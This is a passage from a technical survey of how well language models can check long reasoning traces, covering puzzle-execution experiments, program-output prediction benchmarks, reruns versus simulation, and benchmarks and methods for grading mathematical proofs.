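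A subtler version of the objection is that a model stops early because it expects a full solution to be too long. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) sets out a way to test this on Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for the solution in stages, so that each answer stays short. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses at most eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, which allows about 118 tokens per move for eight disks. It concludes that token limits were not the main reason for failure.

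Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation. The models in the Apple study followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they knew the method but failed to carry it out. This explanation fits Sinha and colleagues' own results, but a constant error rate per move isn't enough to explain such a sudden collapse. A model that solves the six-disk puzzle 90% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 65% of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same. A drop to nearly zero means that the error rate rose with length or that the model changed its approach. Self-conditioning could explain a rising error rate, but the reasoning models in the running-total experiment didn't show it.

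### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) later used the same puzzle for the longest run of model steps in this group of experiments. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the 20-disk version with a separate call for every move. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of all the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the following call. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

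For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded every answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Since a lead of three takes at least three votes, the run needed more than three million calls.

The error rate for a single move did not rise noticeably with the number of disks, whereas performance collapsed in the Apple study. The obvious difference is that each call here received only one position, without a long history of earlier moves. The work took a great many tokens in total, but no single chain of reasoning was long.

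About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues observed that a model that became confused early on tended to repeat itself without making progress. That doesn't mean extra tokens cause errors, but when a step is known to be simple, unusually long reasoning about it is a reason to ask the model again.

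Voting works only if different calls rarely make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, the researchers ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, when they kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

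The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the whole state fits into a short prompt, every step has the same form, exactly one move is right, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle and say they wanted to test execution. The method would be much harder to apply to an AI agent's log, where the state includes every file on a machine and two different commands may both be sensible.

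A grader with a full trace of the puzzle could check the moves in parallel, each with an equally short prompt. The million-step run is therefore fairly direct evidence that a small model could check such a trace reliably, using millions of calls.

### From puzzles to proofs in prose

Experiments like these are good for measuring how the number of reasoning tokens grows with task length, because the researcher controls the length and knows the right answer at every step. They are much weaker evidence about how many tokens a particular proof will take. Even among these simple tasks, the average number of tokens per step ranged from a third in the parity chains to more than a hundred for Qwen3 on the rotations, partly because the models differed and partly because the steps did.

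Steps in an ordinary-language proof vary too much in size for this kind of experiment. A researcher can't double the length of a proof without changing anything else. Repeating an argument adds words without adding difficulty, and switching to a harder theorem changes much more than the length.

Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They note that real tasks can have several correct plans, so a model may depart from the given plan and still be right. The same is true of proofs. The running-total task has only one correct number at each step, so a program can check the answer. A grader reading a proof with an unexpected approach has to decide whether the approach is valid, and none of these experiments measures how well a model does that or how many tokens it takes.

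## Tests of following program executions

The artificial tasks apply one simple rule at every step, whereas in a real program the values computed so far also decide which line runs next. To test whether a model can follow such a program, researchers give it the source code and an input, but no trace and no way to run the code, and ask what the program will print. The model therefore has to do the computation itself. Researchers can easily get the correct answers by running the program.

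Tests on short programs no longer distinguish the best models from one another. CRUXEval, a common benchmark, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predict the functions' outputs correctly 99% of the time, according to *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026).

### Four questions about one program

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested longer runs. Their benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. One of the programs reads a string S of zeros and ones. In slightly simplified form, with both values on a line updated at the same moment, it is:

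```
zeros, ones, total = 0, 0, 0
for each character of S:
    if it is "0":  zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    if it is "1":  zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total = total + ones
print total
```

For the input 00110, the total goes through 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9, so the program prints 9. Chen and colleagues ask four questions about each case. For this program they are:

- What does it print for the short input 00110? (9)
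- What does it print for a long input, "01" repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 iterations? (251,502)
- What are the values of the variables in the long run just before iteration 502? (The total is 63,250 and "ones" is 500.)
- What are their values when the loop ends? (The total is 251,502 and "ones" is 2.)

Four models answered these questions, three of them both with and without reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning "off" means OpenAI's minimal setting. None of the models could use tools.

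| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
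| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four questions, reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 25.2% to 74.8%. This fits the theory that a model without reasoning tokens cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps. Some correct answers without reasoning may be guesses. Qwen did no worse on long runs than on short ones but never got the intermediate values right. Also, when a program prints only "Yes" or a small number, its output is easier to guess than the values of a set of variables.

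For the Python programs, Chen and colleagues also compared each model's answers on the short and long inputs to the same program. In 528 of 2,397 such pairs, the model was right on the short input and wrong on the long one. In 147, it was wrong on the short input and right on the long one. Reasoning was on in 339 of the 528 pairs but only 26 of the 147. The other 121 changes from wrong to right came from models without reasoning, which again suggests guessing.

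The models failed almost completely on the network simplex routine from NetworkX, a Python graph library. The benchmark runs the routine on 30 graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, none of them about intermediate values, and the other six settings scored zero. Chen and colleagues caution that one routine does not represent library code in general. Still, graders are more likely to encounter library code than contest puzzles.

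### Length is only part of the difficulty

Chen and colleagues do not claim that length itself makes the longer runs harder. A different input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers and lengthen the answer. The questions about variables also involve altered source code and a structured answer.

A long run can also have a shortcut. In the example, the odd-numbered characters add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000 to the total, and the even-numbered ones add 2 each, for a total of 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502. A model that notices the pattern needs only a few lines of working to reach the same answer as a model that goes through all 1,002 iterations.

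Chen and colleagues found that doubling the length of the run multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), after adjusting for the model, the type of question and the largest amount of data the program held at once. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because adjusting for the type of question removes the main contrast between short and long runs. The estimate is also unstable, rising to 1.21 when the analysis includes another measure closely correlated with length.

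Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that length is not the only factor in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They asked models for the final values of all variables in three sets of programs in a small version of C. People wrote the first set, a language model translated the second from contest solutions, and a random generator produced the third.

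| Programs | Median lines | Median steps executed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 | 20 | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Translated by a model | 106 | 180 | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| Randomly generated | 794 | 190 | 73% | 57% | 16% |

Going from 20 steps to 180 hardly changed the accuracy of the two stronger models. Accuracy fell much more from the translated programs to the random ones, although their runs are about equally long. The random programs have deeply nested conditions and hundreds of lines that never run, so the main difficulty is probably finding the line that runs next. For a grader, the number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a program is to follow.

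Spiess and colleagues counted decisions instead of steps. Each pass through a loop and each condition the program tests counts as one decision. Average accuracy on CRUXEval functions fell from 58.5% for runs with at most one decision to 33.7% for runs with 27 to 613. These averages pool 14 models, 11 of which are open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. But Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall as the number of decisions rose.

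Some models also follow programs less accurately when the code is unfamiliar. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 99% to 80% when Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs of the CRUXEval functions, and to about 76% when they renamed the variables. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost no accuracy on the changed inputs. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave the models rules that swapped the meanings of "+" and "−". GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the human-written programs fell from nearly 100% to 79%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still got at least 97% right. A model that relies on what code usually does is likely to miss bugs, because buggy code often looks normal.

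*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough length at which simulating code becomes less reliable than running it. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, received a description of a programming problem and had to predict the correct output for a test input. It either wrote a program for the researchers to run or wrote pseudocode (an informal outline of the steps) and worked through it in words. Working through pseudocode was often more accurate for runs of up to about 100 executed lines, and running the program was more accurate beyond that. The crossover depends on how often the generated programs contain bugs, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo could follow exactly 100 lines.

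### Writing out every step

A model can predict a program's output directly or write out the intermediate states first. Nye and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers did better when they wrote the intermediate states, according to the literature review in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026).

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) applied this idea on a large scale by training a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, on data that included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between the line that runs and the resulting values of the local variables, with an ellipsis for values that have not changed. In an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter version, adding Python traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs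 in real software, stayed near 18%. The finished 32-billion-parameter model reaches 94.3% on CRUXEval outputs.

Beck and colleagues trained models that can skip steps. Their "neural debugger" predicts the program's state at the next line, after a whole function call, or at a breakpoint (a line chosen in advance). The 32-billion-parameter version predicts the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of these moves. It scores 83.2% on CRUXEval output prediction, lower than CWM, but the two models also differ in training, so the scores do not show how much skipping steps reduces accuracy.

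A complete trace is much harder to get right than a final answer. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models for every intermediate state of the human-written programs, together with the formal rules that justify each step. No model got more than 35% of these traces entirely right. The four models that got any right had predicted 98% to 100% of the final states under the standard rules. If every program had 20 steps and errors were independent, getting 35% of traces right would mean an error rate of about 5% per step. Some of the errors are due to the unfamiliar notation, in which one step can require several named rules. A model's own notes can be incomplete or contain harmless slips and still lead to the right result. A developer who asks a grader for a formal trace of its work may therefore see errors that did not affect its verdict.

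None of these studies appears to report how many reasoning tokens a model uses per executed step, which a developer would need to know to set a budget. Chen and colleagues had no token counts for their main experiment, so they could not tell whether wrong answers came from mistakes or from models running out of tokens. CWM's format allows a rough estimate of a full trace's length. The original version of the example program executes about six lines per iteration, so its long run executes about 6,000 lines. At an assumed 20 tokens per line, the trace would take about 120,000 tokens of CWM's 131,000-token context window, while the shortcut would take perhaps 100.

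Pointing out a shortcut doesn't reliably save tokens. In a small trial on 12 difficult programs, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct rule about each program, such as a formula relating one iteration to the next. When the model had to give only the program's output, its total reasoning tokens fell by 16.7%, and it got 26 of 36 answers right instead of 24. When it also had to explain its answer, it used 1.9% more tokens and again got 24 right. In some answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value.

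### Checking a trace that is already written

A grader with a full trace needs to make only local checks. None of these studies appears to test this ability by giving a model a finished trace, with or without an error, and asking whether it is correct.

The nearest evidence is the neural debugger's accuracy on single moves. The model predicts the next state from the current one, and a grader could compare that prediction with the record. If one prediction in ten were wrong, the grader would reject a tenth of all correct steps, and only about 3 in 100,000 correct records of 100 steps would pass. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the reported accuracy is above 90%, some of the moves skip many steps, and a larger model with reasoning tokens should do better. Recognising a correct value may also be easier than predicting it.

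A direct test would be easy to build, because a Python interpreter can produce any number of correct traces. A researcher could change the total in the example from 63,250 to 63,252 after iteration 501 and let the program continue. Every later step would follow correctly from the altered total, and the final result would be 251,504. The researcher could then ask models to find the first faulty step in traces of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps to measure the miss rate, and include unaltered traces to measure the false-alarm rate. Recording token counts would show how many a check takes per step.

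### Running the program instead

The grader can instead run the program. The 1,002-iteration example finishes in a fraction of a second, and the grader uses tokens only for the command and the output. It can also insert a few lines that print the variables before iteration 502 and then stop the program, as Chen and colleagues did to get their correct answers. GPT-5.6 Sol got such questions wrong about a third of the time. Python can also record the variables after every line, so an ordinary program can compare a whole trace with the rerun. If the code and input are available and the program always does the same thing, a rerun shows what it does on that input more reliably than any amount of reasoning.

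Rerunning a program doesn't show whether it does what it should. In Han and colleagues' experiment, running the generated program gave the correct output every time when the program was sound but 39.4% of the time when it was faulty. Working through the pseudocode gave the correct output 86.7% of the time when the program was sound and 53.9% of the time when it was faulty. A grader that reruns a faulty program reproduces the fault, so it needs another source for the expected result. A rerun also covers only one input, so a claim about all inputs needs an argument.

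Rerunning a program also cannot prove that it never stops. Spiess and colleagues ended any run that lasted more than five seconds, then read the 11 programs they had cut off and confirmed that all of them contained infinite loops. The models had to recognise the loops from the code alone. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 64% of 36 cases and GPT-5.2 in none, although the prompt included no warning that a program might never finish. On programs that stop with an error message, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 15% to 81% when the prompt included a warning to expect errors.

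Sometimes the grader has no environment that can run the program. Software depends on particular versions of other software, and a log may not list them all. The FAIR CodeGen Team used an AI agent and the projects' own automated build instructions to set up more than 35,000 working environments for *CWM*. They found that documentation written for people could be inaccurate, and that older versions of a project might not run with its current dependencies. Beck and colleagues propose neural debuggers partly for programs that are incomplete or cannot run, since a model can still simulate them.

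Outside services cause a similar problem. If an agent's program fetched a price from a website on Monday, a rerun on Friday may get a different price even if the log is accurate. When the log contains the website's reply, the grader can feed that reply to the program and rerun the rest. Otherwise, it has to trust or guess the reply. Beck and colleagues suggest that a neural debugger could simulate file reads and web requests, but a plausible simulated reply may still differ from the one the program received.

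Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, can behave differently on every run even if nothing outside them changes. In the programming language Go, for example, a scheduler decides which of a program's tasks runs next. In *When the Next Step Is Not One Step*, Hapuarachchi (2026) ran 166 Go programs 100 times each and recorded the next scheduling event at three points in every run. The event varied between runs in all 444 combinations of program and point that had enough usable runs, and a single run showed the most common event only 56% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the method, which matched points by their relative position in the run and so compared slightly different moments. Still, a log can be correct even if one rerun differs from it, and a program can have timing bugs even if one rerun finishes normally.

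Predicting the events worked no better. Hapuarachchi fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Go traces and fed its predictions back to it for up to 15 steps. On average, it made 1.11 valid predictions before an impossible one in programs where a task waits forever, and 0.67 in programs where tasks interfere with each other's data. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the best models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash also did no better on single events than always guessing the most common one. A log of the order of events is more useful to a grader than a rerun or a prediction. Hapuarachchi detected the impossible events with an ordinary program that applies the scheduler's rules, and a grader could check a recorded schedule the same way.

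Rerunning a script that deletes customer records, sends payments or contains malware could repeat the damage. The usual precaution is to rerun it in an isolated copy of the system, but the copy has to include every database and service that affects the script's behaviour. If one is missing, the rerun may fail or take a different branch, and the grader has to work out from the code and the log what happened in the original run.

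## Tests of grading mathematical proofs

A grader can rerun a program, but to check a proof written in ordinary language, it has to decide whether each step follows from the earlier ones and fill in whatever the writer left out. To measure how well models do this, researchers need proofs in which experts have marked the errors, and these take a long time to produce.

### Expert marks for every step

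Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, for the *Hard2Verify* benchmark. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in separate steps, and experts marked each step as correct or faulty. The benchmark has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, 780 of them faulty. Marking a solution took about 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The whole project took more than 500 hours.

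Under the strict marking, a step counts as faulty if it misapplies a theorem, leaves out a case or relies on an earlier faulty step. If step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are faulty, even though 3 + 5 = 8 is correct. The grader therefore has to keep track of which earlier steps were faulty as well as check each step on its own.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders and capped their written output at 32,000 tokens. The table shows how often six of them made errors. A grader passed a proof if it accepted every step. For the last column, graders had to name the first faulty step directly.

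| Grader | Faulty steps passed | Sound steps rejected | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | First faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 14.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
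| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The benchmark combines both kinds of error in one score, the balanced F1. If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of the sound steps and rejects a fraction *b* of the faulty ones, its score is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A grader that accepts everything scores 0, although it judges about 58% of the steps correctly. GPT-5 scored 85.8 on steps, 89.5 on whole proofs and 69.7 on finding the first error.

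The weaker graders passed nearly everything. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, accepted a step that used an equation as if it held everywhere, although the solution had proved it at only one point. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer graders probably do better.

GPT-5's error rates on individual steps do not predict its results on whole proofs. Solutions average about nine steps, so if false alarms were independent, a rate of 5.7% per step would lead GPT-5 to reject about 40% of sound proofs. It rejected only 14%. Flawed proofs average about five faulty steps, so if misses were independent, a miss rate of 21% would mean that GPT-5 almost never accepted all the faulty steps in a proof, yet it passed 6% of flawed proofs. Both kinds of error evidently cluster in certain proofs. Some flawed proofs also have only one or two faulty steps, which makes GPT-5 more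 likely to pass them.

Scores also depend on how the question is asked. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5 judge every step and took the first error from its verdicts, instead of asking for the first error directly, its score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model examine each one more closely, which helps only if the model can recognise the errors.

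Pandit and colleagues also compared how often each of the three models wrote a correct step with how often it judged its own steps correctly. The models usually scored higher at judging, and the paper concludes that checking tends to be easier than solving. But the comparison favours checking, because a model can match its solving score by approving every step. If six of its ten steps are correct and it approves all ten, it has judged 60% of them correctly.

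### One long check or many short ones

OpenAI's GPT-5 and open-weight gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, so Pandit and colleagues could measure the effect of longer reasoning. From the low to the high setting, the balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3%, from about 76 to 86.

The researchers then tried to get the same improvement from many short judgments. They collected 32 judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B at the low setting, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took a majority vote on each step. The votes were hardly better than a single short judgment and far worse than one judgment at the high setting.

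Pandit and colleagues suggest this is because checking steps is inherently sequential, so a grader gains more from extra time on each step than from several rushed judgments. Their experiment does not test this explanation. A grader can check the steps of a full trace in any order. Filling a gap in a prose proof may take long serial reasoning, but the grader can check the other steps without waiting for it. The strict marking adds some dependence between steps, since faults carry forward, but the grader can account for that at the end, using the individual verdicts.

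A simpler explanation is that a majority vote strengthens whichever verdict the grader gives more often. If a grader detects a certain fault in 30% of its readings, a majority of five independent readings will detect it only 16% of the time. Five readings would catch the fault 83% of the time if one objection were enough to reject the step. At the low setting, gpt-oss-20B probably caught about 44% of faulty steps (assuming it accepted as many sound steps as at the high setting), so a majority vote was unlikely to help much.

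The stricter rule also produces more false alarms. If a grader wrongly objects to a sound step in 5% of its readings, the chance of at least one false alarm in five readings is 23%.

Later results show that repeated readings can help. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested GPT-5.4 mini on the same 200 solutions and counted a step as faulty if any of eight runs flagged it. This caught around 90% of the faulty steps. Adding runs caught more faulty steps, but a smaller share of the flags were correct.

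Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, read gpt-oss-120B's repeated judgments of the same proofs and found that at least one judgment often identified the proof's mistake. They then had the model compare its judgments and pick the best. The share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 99% to 91%.

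Repeated judgments also helped models choose the best of several proofs of the same theorem, with gains up to about 32 judgments per proof. For this task, Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the judgments, which preserves how many objections each proof received, unlike a majority vote. A proof with 3 objections in 32 judgments is probably better than one with 14, but both would pass a majority vote.

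Repeating a check can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven of them as correct. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgments nor including a correct solution in the prompt fixed this.

The vote experiment shows that majority voting was a poor substitute for longer reasoning in one 20-billion-parameter model. It is only weak evidence that a grader has to check steps in order. A better test would give one long check as many tokens as several short checks combined, reject a proof if any short check found an error, and compare missed errors and false alarms.

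### Tokens per proof

Few studies of proof grading report how many tokens a check takes. Mahdavi and colleagues report token counts for several models and prompts. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-120B on 429 competition proofs, each graded by a majority vote over five judgments. The token counts are apparently averages for a single judgment.

| Instructions to the grader | Average tokens | Accepted proofs that were sound | Sound proofs accepted |
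|---|---|---|---|
| Review each step, stop at the first error | 14,980 | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Judge by competition standards, forgive small slips | 12,650 | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| The same, with a marking guide for the problem | 6,672 | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Accept only if every step has a rigorous justification | 12,723 | 95.0% | 26.2% |

A grader that uses 12,650 tokens per judgment would use about 1,400 tokens per step if these proofs have about nine steps each, like those of Pandit and colleagues. Five judgments would take about 63,000 tokens, and 32 would take about 400,000. These figures are for short proofs, since the researchers excluded any proof longer than 10,000 tokens.

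Giving the grader a marking guide cut the token count almost in half, presumably because it had less to work out. The token count alone is a poor guide to how reliable a verdict is, since the strictest instructions took about as many tokens as the more forgiving ones but made the grader reject nearly three-quarters of the sound proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried checking the steps in separate calls and accepting a proof only if every step passed, so a single false alarm was enough to reject a proof. The share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 74% to 89%, but the grader accepted only 36% of sound proofs, down from 79%.

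Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, measured token use in a more elaborate system. One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a list of small steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem. Other models judge the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 graduate-level science questions, the system used an average of 44,761 output tokens per question, compared with 5,284 for a single attempt at answering.

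A developer could use about the same number of output tokens as certification by having a model answer each question eight times and keeping only the answers on which enough attempts agree. Gupta and colleagues compared certification with this voting method at a setting where each answered 35% of the questions. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time and the voted answers 82.9%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +18.5 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

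This comparison is only indirect evidence about proofs, because the questions were multiple-choice. The models were also small, with 14 to 20 billion parameters, and the system often failed before it checked anything. In a diagnostic run on 100 questions, 52 ended with an invalid list of steps that no judge saw. The study did not include a grader that reads the whole solution in one call with the same number of tokens.

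The certified answers did not always come with sound reasoning. An outside language model accepted at most 68% of the certified arguments, although 88% of the answers were right. Gupta and colleagues had no human experts or proof assistant to confirm its judgments, so some of the rejections may be mistakes.

### Training graders

Developers can also use computation to train the grader. Barkallah and colleagues list several projects of this kind, including DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025). Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on proofs that people had marked right or wrong. On a separate set of 204 proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 23% to 54%, and the average judgment shortened from 6,327 to 5,271 tokens.

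Training may have taught the model more about style than about mathematics. On problems with a numerical answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mainly learned to recognise features such as missing justifications.

They also found that a rule based on superficial cues was right on 65% of the benchmark's proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if it contains three dashes in a row. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write correct proofs more often than the others, separate sections with dashes. Scores on such a benchmark can therefore overstate how well a grader follows an argument.

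### Planted errors and partial marks

Olympiad judges give each solution between 0 and 7 marks, so they have to find errors and decide how serious they are. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors worth a chosen number of marks. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions.

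The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. The two experts' agreement was 0.76. Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and the best model without them reached 0.53.

Some newer models were still too generous. With majority votes and one standard prompt, Kimi K2.5 gave 2.15 marks too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.38 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. When models had the reference solution and marking scheme, a majority vote over 16 readings improved agreement by only about 5% compared with a single reading. The extra readings probably added little new information, because Ospanov and colleagues used a sampling setting that makes a model's answers very similar.

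They got more out of a method called MABGrader, which compares the possible marks with one another. The model writes an argument for each mark from 0 to 7, and the same model then rates how fair a mark is. The method converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1. After trying every mark once, it chooses for round t the mark g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c·√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of ratings g has received so far. The second term favours marks with few ratings, and c sets how strongly. With c = 0.25 in round 13, a mark with four ratings that average 0.70 has a value of 0.98. A mark with a single rating of 0.25 has a value of 0.82, so the method examines the first mark again.

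With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 readings. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.41 to 0.57, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. A round and a reading may use different numbers of tokens, so these comparisons do not control for token use. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new theorem.

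Planted errors let the researcher control what is wrong, but they may differ from the errors models make on their own. Ospanov and colleagues also automated the planting with Claude Opus 4.6, which writes a flawed solution, criticises it and revises it until the errors match the intended mark. In a sample of 50, the experts' marks agreed with the intended ones at 0.78. A developer could use this method to produce many flawed proofs for training or testing a grader.

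### Dividing a long proof into modules

Before a grader can check a step in a long proof, it has to find the definitions and lemmas the step relies on. Barkallah and colleagues make this easier by having a model rewrite the proof as modules. Each module states its premises and conclusion and gives a proof in ordinary language. The rewrite also records which modules use the conclusions of others, and which assumptions a module inherits from the part of the proof that contains it.

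For example, an early module in one flawed olympiad solution proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The rewritten version puts the two statements together, so a grader can notice the difference without rereading the whole solution.

The procedure works as follows:

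1. A model translates the proof into modules. Separate calls compare each module with the original, because a translation that silently repaired an error would hide it.
2. One call per module checks whether its proof establishes its conclusion, assuming that the conclusions it cites are true.
3. A final call reviews all the objections and decides which of them are real errors in the original proof.
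4. The system repeats these stages several times and counts an error if any run reports it.

Barkallah and colleagues prove that if no module is longer than L or more than D levels deep, the context each check needs is at most proportional to L(L + D + 1), however long the whole proof is. The number of checks grows with the number of modules, so the total number of tokens grows linearly. The theorem assumes that the proof is already divided into small modules. In the experiment on olympiad solutions, the average context per check did not grow with the length of the solution.

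On those solutions, the modules mainly reduced false objections. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini caught around 90% of the faulty steps with or without the modules, but it raised 28% fewer false objections per proof with them.

Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later corrected specific errors, 109 in total. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of these errors, although it found more with modules than without. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be correct, since authors may not find or disclose every mistake.

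A third test used 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with modules and 54% without, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of its objections were right in both cases. Further runs raised the share of errors found with modules to 71% but hardly changed the share found without them, which suggests that GPT-5.5 overlooks the same errors each time it reads the original proof.

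Checking an olympiad solution in modules takes at least 22 calls, while reading the original takes one. A solution has about ten modules, so one run takes one call to translate it, about ten to compare the modules with the original, about ten to check them and one to review the objections. The comparison with the original makes up about a quarter of the cost and improves the results only slightly.

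Extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. Barkallah and colleagues also checked each original step in its own call, which included the whole solution. This used roughly as much computation as checking the modules, but it took six runs, or about 56 calls, to catch as many faulty steps as a single reading of the solution. Some of the gain comes from the clearer format, since reading the rewritten proof in one call, without separate checks, already gave better results than reading the original. The module checks also run independently of one another, which is further evidence that checking isn't inherently sequential.

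None of these studies appears to report accuracy by proof length. GPT-5.4 mini did much worse on research papers than on olympiad solutions, but the papers also contain harder mathematics, and the two benchmarks count errors differently. A researcher could isolate the effect of length by putting the same faulty lemma into several versions of a paper, each with a different number of correct, unrelated lemmas around it.

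### Using a proof assistant

When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, the proof assistant's kernel, a small program with fixed rules, checks every inference. Checking the steps therefore takes no reasoning tokens, however long the proof is.

The work is instead in writing the formal proof, which is often several times as long as the original. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries still lack much of what is needed for modern research, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with help from AI.

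Gupta and colleagues note that someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem has the same meaning as the original. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "a − b is never negative" therefore has a valid proof in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

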